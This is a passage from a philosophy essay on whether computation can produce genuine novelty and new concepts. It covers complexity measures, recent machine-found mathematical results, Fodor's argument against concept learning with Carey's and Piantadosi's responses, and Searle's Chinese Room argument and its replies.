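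Kolmogorov complexity also does not measure what Amigo values. A computer can raise the complexity of its output by taking in random bits from a physical source. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that a string of $n$ random bits has less than a $2^{-c}$ chance of having complexity $n - c$ or lower. For 1,000 bits, the chance of a complexity of 990 or lower is under one in a thousand. So the string that the machine prints has no author, yet it is very probably one that nobody has seen before.

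Amigo replies that such novelty comes from the random input, not from an agent's reasons. He is right, but complexity does not measure reasons. If anything, acting for good reasons lowers complexity. A person who always buys the cheaper of two identical tickets is easy to predict from the prices, so the choices add almost no information. A person who chooses by coin flip adds one bit per ticket.

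Human mathematics makes the difficulty worse. If a theorem has a proof in some formal system, a short program can find one by checking every possible string of symbols in order of length until it reaches a valid proof. That proof has hardly any more complexity than the statement of the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. If a standard formal system can express a proof of it, then by this measure a proof need add almost nothing to that line. The measure is not much use for deciding whether machines can discover things if it counts so little as new in one of the most celebrated human discoveries.

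### What a reader with limited time can learn

A program that checks every possible proof might have to run for longer than the age of the universe. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect this, because it measures a program's length, not its running time. This amounts to assuming that working out consequences takes no time, an assumption Turing warned against.

In 1988 the computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, a measure that takes computing time into account. An object's depth is roughly how long a computer needs to produce it from the shortest possible program, or nearly the shortest. A million zeros are shallow. So are a million coin flips, since their shortest program simply prints them. A table of the moon's positions over a century is deeper. Bennett pointed out that such a table contains no more information than the equations and starting positions used to calculate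 it, but it saves its owner the effort of repeating the calculation. Lovelace's corrected lunar numbers would have been valuable in the same way.

Finzi and colleagues ask instead how much structure an observer with limited computing time can learn from some data. One of the cases that prompted their work is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so Kolmogorov complexity implies that the trained network contains little information, even though the network is large and its play is superhuman.

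Their measure is called epiplexity. Suppose that a reader can only use programs that run within a time limit $T$. The reader wants the shortest complete description of some data $X$, made up of a program $P$ that captures the patterns and the extra bits needed to record whatever $P$ fails to predict. The best program is

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}.$$

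The length of this program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data. The extra bits are the part that looks random to a reader with that time limit.

Computation can increase either the apparent randomness in data or the structure there is to learn. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin flips, if the usual assumptions of cryptography hold. This creates a lot of apparent randomness but almost nothing to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, by contrast, a simple rule turns the cells of a grid on and off, and patterns appear that travel across the grid and interact predictably. A reader with unlimited time could just apply the rule, but one with limited time does better to learn the kinds of pattern and how they behave, and may end up with a longer program than the one that generated the data.

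Computation can therefore create information for any reader with limited time, which includes every person and every actual machine. How much it creates is less certain. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow. Their proof assumes that certain functions are hard to reverse. Their estimates using neural networks are larger. They also point out that structure in the data need not be useful for any particular task.

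Epiplexity does not identify an author either. The rule of the Game of Life produces gliders, the game's best-known moving pattern. But it would be odd to credit the rule with the concept GLIDER, which belongs to whoever or whatever learned to pick gliders out and predict them.

### Machine discoveries in mathematics

Machines have produced their clearest new results in mathematics, where people can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. Much of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, and the news site SiliconANGLE (2026) explains in its report on them that a Lean certificate removes the need to trust the model. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the answer matters. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed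 at the time.

Lean cannot establish that a result is new, as an episode in October 2025 showed. Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports the reply from Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's many hundreds of problems. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. This was useful work, but the credit for the solutions belonged to the people who wrote the papers.

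The results of 2026 are much stronger. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said he had found it using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, mention both cases but quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about such evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." It is also often unclear how much human experts guided the model.

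Their benchmark was an attempt to do better. Bloom picked 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he thought especially interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean without human help, in a single attempt with a budget of \$300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from 1 September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five and cost more than \$220,000 in computing. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or machines had solved 17 of the problems. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI that month.

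If the Lean statements accurately represent the problems, these are new results, but it is harder to say whether they contain new concepts. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method. One of Astra's solutions in the benchmark run was a counterexample, which can settle a question without introducing a new concept, even if finding it took ingenuity. A new concept would be more likely to appear within a proof, as a definition or technique that people then found useful for other problems. Nobody could have known within a few weeks whether the solutions contained anything useful in this way, and Epoch AI said it was waiting for mathematicians to digest them.

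People contributed a great deal to the proofs. They posed and selected the problems and trained the model on human mathematics, and the agent could consult 476,000 mathematics papers. Lovelace thought the Engine's users had to specify its steps, but nobody could have done so here because nobody knew how to prove the conjectures that Astra proved. Epoch AI's researchers only knew how to order the model to look for a proof. It seems fair to say that the proofs originated with the model, in the modest sense that nobody had known them or written them down before. Delacroix and Amigo would also require an agent with a purpose of its own, and a Lean certificate is not evidence of that.

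OpenAI's October release was far larger and is harder to assess. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which partly addresses Tao's complaint. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean formalization. According to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI published about half the results without full verification.

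Press reports disagreed about what outside experts had confirmed. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed the findings. Results without a Lean proof are best treated as claims until specialists check them.

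The model's share of the credit is also less certain here than in Epoch AI's experiment. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not release the prompts, and a prompt can contain a lot of mathematical guidance. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI acknowledges some exceptions to its usual procedure. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two, a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture. People edited the zeta paper, but only to make it more readable.

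Mint reports that some mathematicians also question whether AI-generated solutions are clear enough for others to build on. A correct proof establishes a new result even if nobody understands it. But if the proof contains a new concept, someone will have to extract that concept before human mathematicians can use it.

Credit would be harder still to assign if a model had been given researchers' unpublished findings. Suppose biologists study an enzyme system for years and describe their results to a language model, which then proposes an account of how the system works. The proposal might be a further inference or little more than a restatement of what the biologists typed in. Telling which would require a record of what they shared, when they shared it and what the model did with it. The account could be new to science in either case, and could even contain a new concept, so its novelty would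 not show who came up with the idea.

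## A program that learns to count and the origin of new concepts

A machine can prove a theorem that nobody had proved and still use only concepts that people gave it. Jerry Fodor, who defended the idea that thinking is a kind of computation, was writing about human beings when he argued that no learner can learn a new basic concept. Some psychologists have answered him with evidence about how small children learn to count, and in 2012 three cognitive scientists published a program that learns number words in similar stages. The program's starting materials fit on one page, so we can check what it has at the end that it lacked at the beginning.

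### Fodor's argument

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that people think in an inner language whose basic symbols are concepts. His argument about learning goes roughly like this:

1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what falls under it and testing that hypothesis against experience.
2. A learner who forms the hypothesis must already have the concepts needed to state it.
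3. So a learner can acquire a concept this way only by building it out of concepts the learner already has.

Cain illustrates the second step with a child learning the word "dog". The child has to guess that "dog" means *dog*, and nobody can make that guess without the concept DOG. So the child already has the concept and learns only which word goes with it.

Under the 1975 argument, people can learn complex concepts, such as STRIPED UMBRELLA, by combining simpler ones. But Fodor thought that most concepts with a one-word name, such as CARBURETOR, have no simpler parts, so he concluded that they must be innate. He also concluded that nobody can learn a language with more expressive power than one they already know (Amini, 2023, *Fodor on Concepts and Language*). A language's expressive power is the range of things that someone can say or think in it.

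Fodor went further in *LOT 2* (2008), where he wrote that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused". He argued that a learner testing whether something is a striped umbrella must already be able to think of it as one, so even complex concepts cannot come from testing hypotheses. Japola-Desvergnes (2013), in *No More Mad-Dog Concept Nativism*, takes this to mean that all concepts are innate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* point out that Fodor by then distinguished "innate" from "unlearned". A person might acquire a concept through a change in the brain that is not learning, much as people acquire headaches.

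The argument doesn't depend on what the learner is made of, so if it works, it applies to children as much as to computers. The same is true of Locke's limit on simple ideas.

### How children learn to count

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, rejects Fodor's conclusion. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), she agrees that some concepts are innate, including those of objects, agents and approximate number. But she argues that children later acquire concepts that their earlier ones could not express.

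Number is her main example. Infants can keep track of three or four separate objects at once. They also have a sense of approximate quantity, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 10 from 11. As they learn a language, they pick up distinctions such as singular and plural. None of these abilities lets them represent exactly seven.

American middle-class children can recite the first few number words soon after their second birthday, and can point to objects as they count them. It takes them another year and a half or two years to learn how counting represents number. At first they know only what "one" means. They will hand over one toy if someone asks for one, but they treat all the other number words as meaning roughly "some". Seven to nine months later they work out "two", then "three" and sometimes "four". A child at the "two" stage who is asked for five toys grabs a handful, even if they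 can recite the words up to ten. Then, at about three and a half, children seem to work out the rest of the words on their list all at once.

A child's stage is the same across different tasks. A child who can hand over only one or two objects on request also cannot estimate the size of larger sets, or say what number results when someone adds one object to a larger set. The stages therefore probably do not just reflect difficulty with handing over objects.

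Carey explains the last step by a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The child begins with a memorized list of number words that serve as placeholders. The child knows their order, as with "a, b, c, d", but not what they stand for. The child then connects "one" with a mental model of a single object, "two" with a model of a pair, and so on up to three or four. Eventually the child notices that moving to the next word goes with adding one object, and guesses that the same holds for the rest of the list. "Seven" now means one more than "six", although the child has never had a mental model of seven separate objects.

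She finds the same process at school. Many children think a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing, because they do not yet distinguish weight from density. When a teacher tells them density equals weight divided by volume, "density" is only a placeholder for them. They start to give it a meaning by working through problems, such as how fifty grains of rice can weigh something if one grain weighs nothing.

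If Carey is right, Fodor's second step is too strong, because a learner can start with a symbol and only later understand it. But her account depends on the child's guess about the rest of the list. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, argue that this guess is ambiguous. Suppose a child's numbers start again after ten, so "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. This child would agree with everyone else about "one", "two" and "three". One real child told an interviewer that the numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then return to zero. According to Rips and colleagues, children need further knowledge to rule out such systems, and once they have it, they no longer need bootstrapping.

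### A program that learns number words

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, set out to show that bootstrapping is not circular. Their program looks for a rule that takes a set of objects and returns a number word. It builds its rules from fifteen basic operations:

- three tests, for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members;
- four operations on sets: picking out one member, removing members, combining two sets, and finding what two sets share;
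- the logical operations *and*, *or*, *not* and *if*;
- three operations on the memorized list of number words: going to the next word, going back a word, and checking whether two words are the same;
- recursion, which lets a rule apply itself to another set.

The program has no test for four members and no operation that adds one to a number. It starts with the order of the number words, which two-year-olds also know.

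A rule that matches the behaviour of a child who knows only "one" and "two" looks like this:

$$
\text{word}(S) = \begin{cases} \text{“one”} & \text{if } S \text{ has exactly one member} \\ \text{“two”} & \text{if } S \text{ has exactly two members} \\ \text{undefined} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The rule that the program eventually reaches is hardly any longer:

$$
\text{word}(S) = \begin{cases} \text{“one”} & \text{if } S \text{ has exactly one member} \\ \text{next}(\text{word}(S \text{ without one member})) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
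$$

Given three ducks, this rule sets one aside and applies itself to the other two. It then sets another aside and applies itself to the last duck, for which it returns "one". For each duck set aside, it moves to the next word in the list, first "two" and then "three". The same steps work for a set of any size, as long as the list of words does not run out.

The program chooses between rules by Bayesian inference, which combines how plausible a rule was at the outset with how well it predicts the data. For a rule $L$ and a series of observed words $w_1, w_2, \dots$, each heard in the presence of a set $S_i$,

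$$
P(L \mid \text{data}) \propto P(L) \prod_i P(w_i \mid S_i, L).
$$

The first factor, $P(L)$, is higher for rules that are short and reuse the same operations. It also includes a large penalty for recursion, which Piantadosi and colleagues justify by the extra memory and time that recursion takes. The second factor is higher for rules that predict the words well. In their main example, which has a list of ten words, a word has a probability of 0.775 if the rule predicts it, 0.1 if the rule is undefined for that set, and 0.025 if the rule predicts a different word. A rule therefore scores better by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one, which is why the program does not begin by calling every set "one".

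The recursion penalty in this example multiplies a rule's starting probability by about $e^{-25}$, or roughly one in seventy billion. Each correct use of "four" or a higher word in the program's input gives the recursive rule a factor of 7.75 over a rule that stops at three. Thirteen such cases outweigh the penalty, ignoring differences in length and any wrongly used words.

Piantadosi and colleagues simulated the data. They counted how often each number word occurs in transcripts of English conversations with children between 20 and 40 months old, where "one" is by far the most common. They then generated sets of objects with words attached, some of them wrong, to match these frequencies. With very little data, the program favours a rule that covers only "one". As the data increase, it moves to rules that also cover "two" and then "three", and then jumps to the recursive rule. This order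 follows from the frequencies and the penalty. Adding a separate test for a common word is worth the penalty, but the higher words are rare, so the program does better to cover them all at once when it has enough examples.

After 200 observations, the three most probable rules all name every set from one to ten correctly. The recursive rule above is nearly 60,000 times more probable than the best rule that stops at "three", which ranks 1,423rd.

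The model accounts for the order of the stages better than for the timing of the jump. The usual order appears for recursion penalties that differ by more than nineteen orders of magnitude, but the timing depends on the penalty. Without a penalty, the program jumps too early, soon after it learns "one". With a very large penalty, it spends a long time at "four". Since the researchers chose the penalty, the model doesn't explain why children make the jump when they do.

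### Whether the program already had the concept

The model partly answers the 2006 objection. The program can form rules that start again after a certain number, but they are longer than the ordinary counting rule and fit ordinary speech less well. When Piantadosi and colleagues relabelled the data so that sets of six were called "one" and sets of seven "two", the program learned a rule that starts again after five, though they had to adjust the search so that it tried more rules of the right kind. So the program does not have the ordinary numbers built in as the only possibility.

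Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013) reply in *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?* that what the program learns still fits infinitely many unusual number systems. The integers might stop at ten, for example, or the list of words might loop back to "one". Piantadosi and colleagues had conceded that they did not model how children learn that the next word is always a new one, though they expected similar methods to work. The objection seems fair against any claim that the program has the full concept of a natural number, but it matters less for the narrower claim that the program has learned to count up to ten.

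A more serious objection is that the program only recombines its fifteen operations, so its language can express exactly what it could express before. Rips and colleagues therefore think that the model supports Fodor better than Carey. Fodor could say that the program was able to state the recursive rule from the start, since it could not have tested a rule it was unable to state.

Piantadosi and colleagues largely accept this description. They think new concepts come from combining old operations in new ways, and that a small set of operations can be enough to express any computation. They suggest that even BUREAUCRAT could be such a combination, though this is a large extrapolation from ten number words and nobody has written the combination out. If they are right, Fodor's argument no longer implies that CARBURETOR was in some sense already in the brains of people who lived before engines,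 because only the means of building the concept would have to be innate.

There is also some evidence that the program does not learn quite as children do. It jumps to the recursive rule because its input includes higher number words that its earlier rules cannot handle. If children learned the same way, hearing more of "one", "two" and "three" would not help a child who already understands those words. But in experiments, extra practice at counting small sets did help children make the jump. This fits Carey's account better, because she thinks children need to notice a pattern in the first few numbers.

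The program's more general assumption, that young children can search for procedures, has better support. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* describes tests on children in the United States and among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia. Children who did not yet understand counting performed above chance on nearly all the measures, and about as well as children who understood it. Their ability to discover rules apparently developed before they understood counting, as both Piantadosi and Fodor would expect.

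### What a learner can express and what it can use

The best reply to Fodor is to distinguish what a system can express in principle from what it has available for use. A new computer with a programming language can express every chess program, but it cannot play chess until a person or some process writes one. The finished program uses only the language's original instructions, but this does not mean that the computer could play chess all along.

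Similarly, the number-learning program could always express the recursive rule, but at first no state in it used that rule to name anything. The rule contains six of the fifteen operations, and there are $15^6$, or about 11 million, sequences of six, though most make no sense. Finding the right combination takes work, and afterward the program can name sets of seven, which it could not do before.

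Philosophers who side with Fodor answer that the child had SEVEN from the start and only later showed it. Carey (2014) reports that Georges Rey makes this objection, accusing her of confusing the possession of a concept with its manifestation. But a child who has SEVEN only in this sense cannot recognize seven things, reason about them or give them to anyone, so ordinary talk about having a concept must mean something more. Rey's distinction is still useful because anyone who replies this way must concede that the program has not acquired a new concept, if a concept is new only when the system's language could not have expressed it.

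*Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) attacks the circularity more directly by rejecting Fodor's assumption that anyone who forms a hypothesis must already have been able to form it. People sometimes do by luck what they have no ability to do. For example, someone can open a combination lock by turning the dial at random, without having been able to open it at will. Many cognitive scientists think the mind tests hypotheses by random sampling. The number program works this way too, changing a small piece of a rule at random and usually keeping the change if it helps. It can therefore come across the recursive rule without first being able to produce it on demand.

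This is a good answer to the 2008 version of the argument, which says that learning a concept requires having it already. It is a weaker answer to the claim about expressive power, because random sampling can find a hypothesis only if the learner's language already contains it.

### Programs that build their own libraries

The number program learns a single rule for naming the number of objects in a set. The rule is not yet much of a concept, because the program cannot use it for anything else, such as deciding whether nine is more than six. Piantadosi and colleagues note that the program does not explicitly know that adding one object means moving one word further in the count list. An observer can see this from the rule, but the program cannot examine its own rules.

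Library-learning programs also store useful combinations and treat them as new basic operations. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, alternates between solving problems and searching its solutions for shared pieces to add to its library. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* applies the same approach to people, who can build complex ideas despite limited memory and attention because they reuse what they have already worked out.

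Storage matters because it can greatly reduce the number of sequences a program has to search. Suppose a problem needs a sequence of twelve operations, with fifteen to choose from at each step. There are about 130 trillion such sequences. If the program has already stored six of the twelve as a single new operation, it needs only seven steps with sixteen operations to choose from, which gives about 268 million sequences. Its language can express exactly the same things as before, but a solution that was out of reach may now be easy to find, and the program can reuse the stored operation in later solutions to quite different problems.

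In a 2026 draft, *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, Das, Cheyette and colleagues argue that earlier programs have not answered Fodor's deepest objection, because their designers supplied everything the final concept needs. The learner in their model starts with two ways of representing quantity, tracking up to four objects and estimating larger amounts. Once it has learned the first three number words, it detects that each word adds one object to the one before. It can then save memory by storing that pattern instead of three separate meanings. But the pattern fails after four, because the learner cannot track more objects than that. So it introduces a new kind of quantity, in which the number words themselves are the values and "five" is one more than "four".

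This model explains several facts that the 2012 program does not. Extra practice with small numbers helps it by making the pattern easier to detect. It also has separate procedures for comparing and adding numbers, which it can keep improving after it learns to count. Many children who can hand over any number of toys they are asked for still cannot say whether nine is more than six, and the model goes through a similar stage. It also matches some differences between languages. Slovenian has a special grammatical form for two things, and the model learns "two" sooner when its language has such a form, as Slovenian children do. Das and colleagues also apply the approach to fractions, where children often treat the top and bottom numbers as separate whole numbers and add one half to one third to get two fifths.

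The results are early, and the model chose from only 75 candidate systems for the whole numbers and 110 for fractions, not from an open-ended space of possible concepts. The researchers say that only the direction of the differences between languages matters, not their size. They also assume that the learner has a general capacity for symbolic thought that could express the new numbers from the beginning, but has difficulty using it until something in its surroundings, such as the list of number words, suggests how. Fodor's claim about expressive power therefore survives here too, and the model adds a better account of how a concept becomes available.

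Computation can produce usable concepts that a system did not have before, if "new" means newly available rather than newly expressible. This answers the argument that a computer creates no concepts because it only rearranges what it was given. It leaves open whether the program's word "three" is about three of anything or only seems so to its readers. If someone insists that a new concept must be newly expressible, the parity reply applies again, because Fodor's argument covers children too.

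## The Chinese Room and what symbols mean to the machine that uses them

The counting program's word "three" may mean something only to the people who read it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program, however good, can never make symbols mean anything to the machine. His is the best-known defence of the claim that a computer's symbols have only derived content, which is meaning that people give them.

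### The man in the room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but such a program could answer that he did not, because it had a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers thought that programs like this literally understood the stories. Searle used the name "strong AI" for their view that running the right program is enough for understanding, whatever the computer is made of. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers only as useful tools for studying the mind.

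To test strong AI, Searle imagined himself running a program that answers questions about stories. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and does not understand a word of the Chinese ones. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, he concludes that the computer would not understand the Chinese stories either.

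Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, later set out the general argument in steps:

1. Programs are formal: they work on symbols by their shapes, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have content: thoughts are about things.
3. Form does not suffice for content.
4. So running a program does not suffice for having a mind.

Searle uses the room to support the third step. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree that the room does not understand Chinese but object that the third step already contains nearly all of the conclusion. They imagine a critic of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet around in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that Maxwell is wrong. The magnet does produce waves, but it moves about $10^{15}$ times too slowly for anyone to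 see them. The Chinese Room might be an equally poor demonstration of what symbol manipulation can do.

Searle replies that electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists can investigate, while 0s and 1s have no physical properties left to discover. That is true of a program as an abstract object, but defenders of strong AI are talking about running programs, which are physical processes with physical effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* repeats a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which recipes are purely formal, form is not enough to make something crumbly, and so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. The general argument therefore depends on whether the room shows that a program can run without producing any understanding.

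### The systems reply

Many critics answer that the man is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle finds it implausible that a man and some bits of paper could understand what the man alone does not. He also imagines that the man memorizes the rules and the symbols, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside the man, but he still does not know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

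The appeal to implausibility is weak, because wholes often have abilities that their parts lack. A clock keeps time, for example, though none of its parts can do so alone. The argument about memorizing the rules is better, but it assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, nothing inside the person does either. Jack Copeland, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that parts of a person's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even though the person could not solve them.

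David Cole develops the point by imagining the conversation. Suppose that people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle, and his memories and opinions would not influence them. Any understanding the program produced would belong to someone else, much as one games console can run both a clever character and a stupid one. Searle would be ignorant of Chinese whether or not his work was producing a mind that knew it, so his ignorance is poor evidence that there is no such mind.

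This seems to answer the memorizing case, but it does not show that the system understands anything. Searle is right that his critics' only grounds for saying it understands are that the room runs a program and gives good answers, and whether that is enough is the question in dispute. He adds that one can also describe a stomach as processing information, and nobody thinks stomachs understand.

### The robot reply

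Most people know what hamburgers are because they have seen or eaten them, or have heard about them from people who have. Some critics therefore accept that a computer shut in a room would not understand the word "hamburger", but think it could if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms.

Searle answers, correctly, that the robot reply gives up strong AI as he defined it, because it requires causal connections to the world as well as a program. He also argues that these connections would add no understanding. He imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from its camera and some of those he sends out move its limbs. He knows none of this and still only matches shapes.

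Jerry Fodor, who agreed with Searle that running a program is not enough for having beliefs, found this second answer unconvincing. It shows at most that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of link between a robot and its surroundings, and other links might be the right kind. Searle's inference from his own ignorance is also a problem, because the robot reply is about whether the robot's states stand for hamburgers, while his example is about whether he knows what they stand for. Daniel Dennett accuses him of confusing content with consciousness of content. As with the two meanings of "original content", a state might be about something independently of any interpreter even if its subject doesn't grasp what it is about.

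Searle anticipated this objection. He wrote that when a computer prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2", the symbol has no interpretation at all "as far as the computer is concerned", which is a stronger claim than that the computer lacks information about what the symbol means. The quoted phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that only the users connect the symbol with the number, or that the computer is not aware of any connection. The man's ignorance supports only the second reading. Whether a camera could connect a robot's states with hamburgers without help from users depends on how physical states get content in general. Searle rejects the causal theories that would allow this, but his example of a man inside the robot doesn't refute them.

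### The brain-simulator reply

One objection to Searle supposes that a program simulates every nerve cell in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. If the computer doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see why the speaker does. Searle responds by replacing the computer with a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and has the man open and close valves according to the program. The right answers come out at the far end, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle argues that, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity without its power to produce thoughts.

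Searle's comparison with simulated rain is a useful warning, but some simulations do produce what they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator gives sums as good as the calculator's, and Searle grants that his adding machine has "calculating capacities". He needs a reason to think understanding is more like rain than like calculation.

Searle's reason is that brains produce minds through particular biological processes. He gives the example of thirst, which arises, at least in some cases, when the chemical angiotensin II acts on cells in the hypothalamus. This shows that the chemical matters for human thirst, but it doesn't rule out something else doing the same job. Searle agrees, and says that anything else with a mind would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's. He does not say which of the brain's many powers matter.

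Critics have tried to make this gap harder to accept. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, surgeons gradually replace the failing neurons of a man called Otto with artificial ones. Searle operates these by radio from his room, following a program, and each releases the same chemicals at the same moments as the neuron it replaced. Otto would keep talking exactly as before. It is hard to believe that at some point he would stop meaning anything by what he said, or to identify when that would happen. Searle could still accept that it would. He could also reply that the artificial neurons physically affect their living neighbours, which a program alone does not.

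Searle thought his argument applied to artificial neural networks too. If a hall full of English speakers did the calculations of a network's units, none of them would learn Chinese, and one man could do all the calculations himself, one at a time. By this reasoning, a language model is another Chinese Room. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, similarly argues that modern neural networks make mistakes because computation cannot produce understanding.

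A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one. At one operation a second, the man in Searle's room would take more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. Dennett thinks that speed is essential to intelligence, while Tim Maudlin thinks that a very slow system could still think. Even if Maudlin is right, nobody has reliable intuitions about what a process on this scale would amount to, so the feeling that it obviously contains no understanding deserves less weight than Searle gives it.

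### Whether computation is in the physics

Searle at first took for granted that computers manipulate symbols, and denied only that the symbols mean anything to them. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his March 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, he withdrew that assumption and argued that nothing in a machine's physics makes it a computer. A voltage is a 1 only because someone treats it as a 1, much as a natural object shaped like a chair functions as a chair only if someone uses it as one. Thermostats, like computers, can be made of many different materials, but a thermostat is a thermostat because of a physical effect it produces.

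His most startling example was the wall behind him, which he said was running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern of movement among its molecules had the same structure as the program. By this reasoning, a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. If he is right, strong AI has a serious problem, because a mind can hardly consist of computation if nothing computes until some mind interprets it as computing.

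Suppose that a program passes through the states $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$ during one run, and that the wall passes through the states $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$, all different, in the same period. If $w_1$ stands for $p_1$, $w_2$ for $p_2$, and so on, the wall matches the program at every step, but only for that run. The program also determines what would have happened if the typist had pressed K instead of J, and nothing about the wall corresponds to this.

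Chalmers, Ned Block and other critics therefore say that a system runs a program only if it would also behave correctly in cases that never arise. Roughly, there must be a fixed mapping from its physical states to the program's states such that, for every state $p$ and input $i$,

$$
\text{if the system were in state } p \text{ and received } i, \text{ it would go into state } \delta(p, i),
$$

where $\delta$ is the program's rule for what comes next. The wall fails this test. A working computer passes, because its circuits make all these conditional statements true.

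Searle grants that a stricter definition along these lines could probably exclude walls, but he insists that computation would still depend on an interpreter. He is partly right. He mentions an example of Block's in which the 0s and 1s are 4 and 7 volts. Suppose a circuit outputs 7 volts when both of its inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If 7 volts means 1 | If 7 volts means 0 |
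|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 7 and 4 | 4 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 4 and 7 | 4 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The same circuit computes "and" if 7 volts means 1, and "or" if 7 volts means 0. Asking how the circuit would behave in other cases doesn't settle which one it computes, because both descriptions give the same voltages in every case.

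Causal structure rules out nearly all of the computations that one could read into a machine, but it may leave more than one. A defender of strong AI can reply that the pattern of causes and effects matters, not the labels we give it. That pattern is the same on either reading, and nobody assigned it. Searle accepts that such patterns exist in nature, but he refuses to call them computations unless someone uses them that way. His opponents could stop calling them computations and claim instead that the right causal pattern is enough for a mind, which his argument about observers does not address.

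### Lerchner's version

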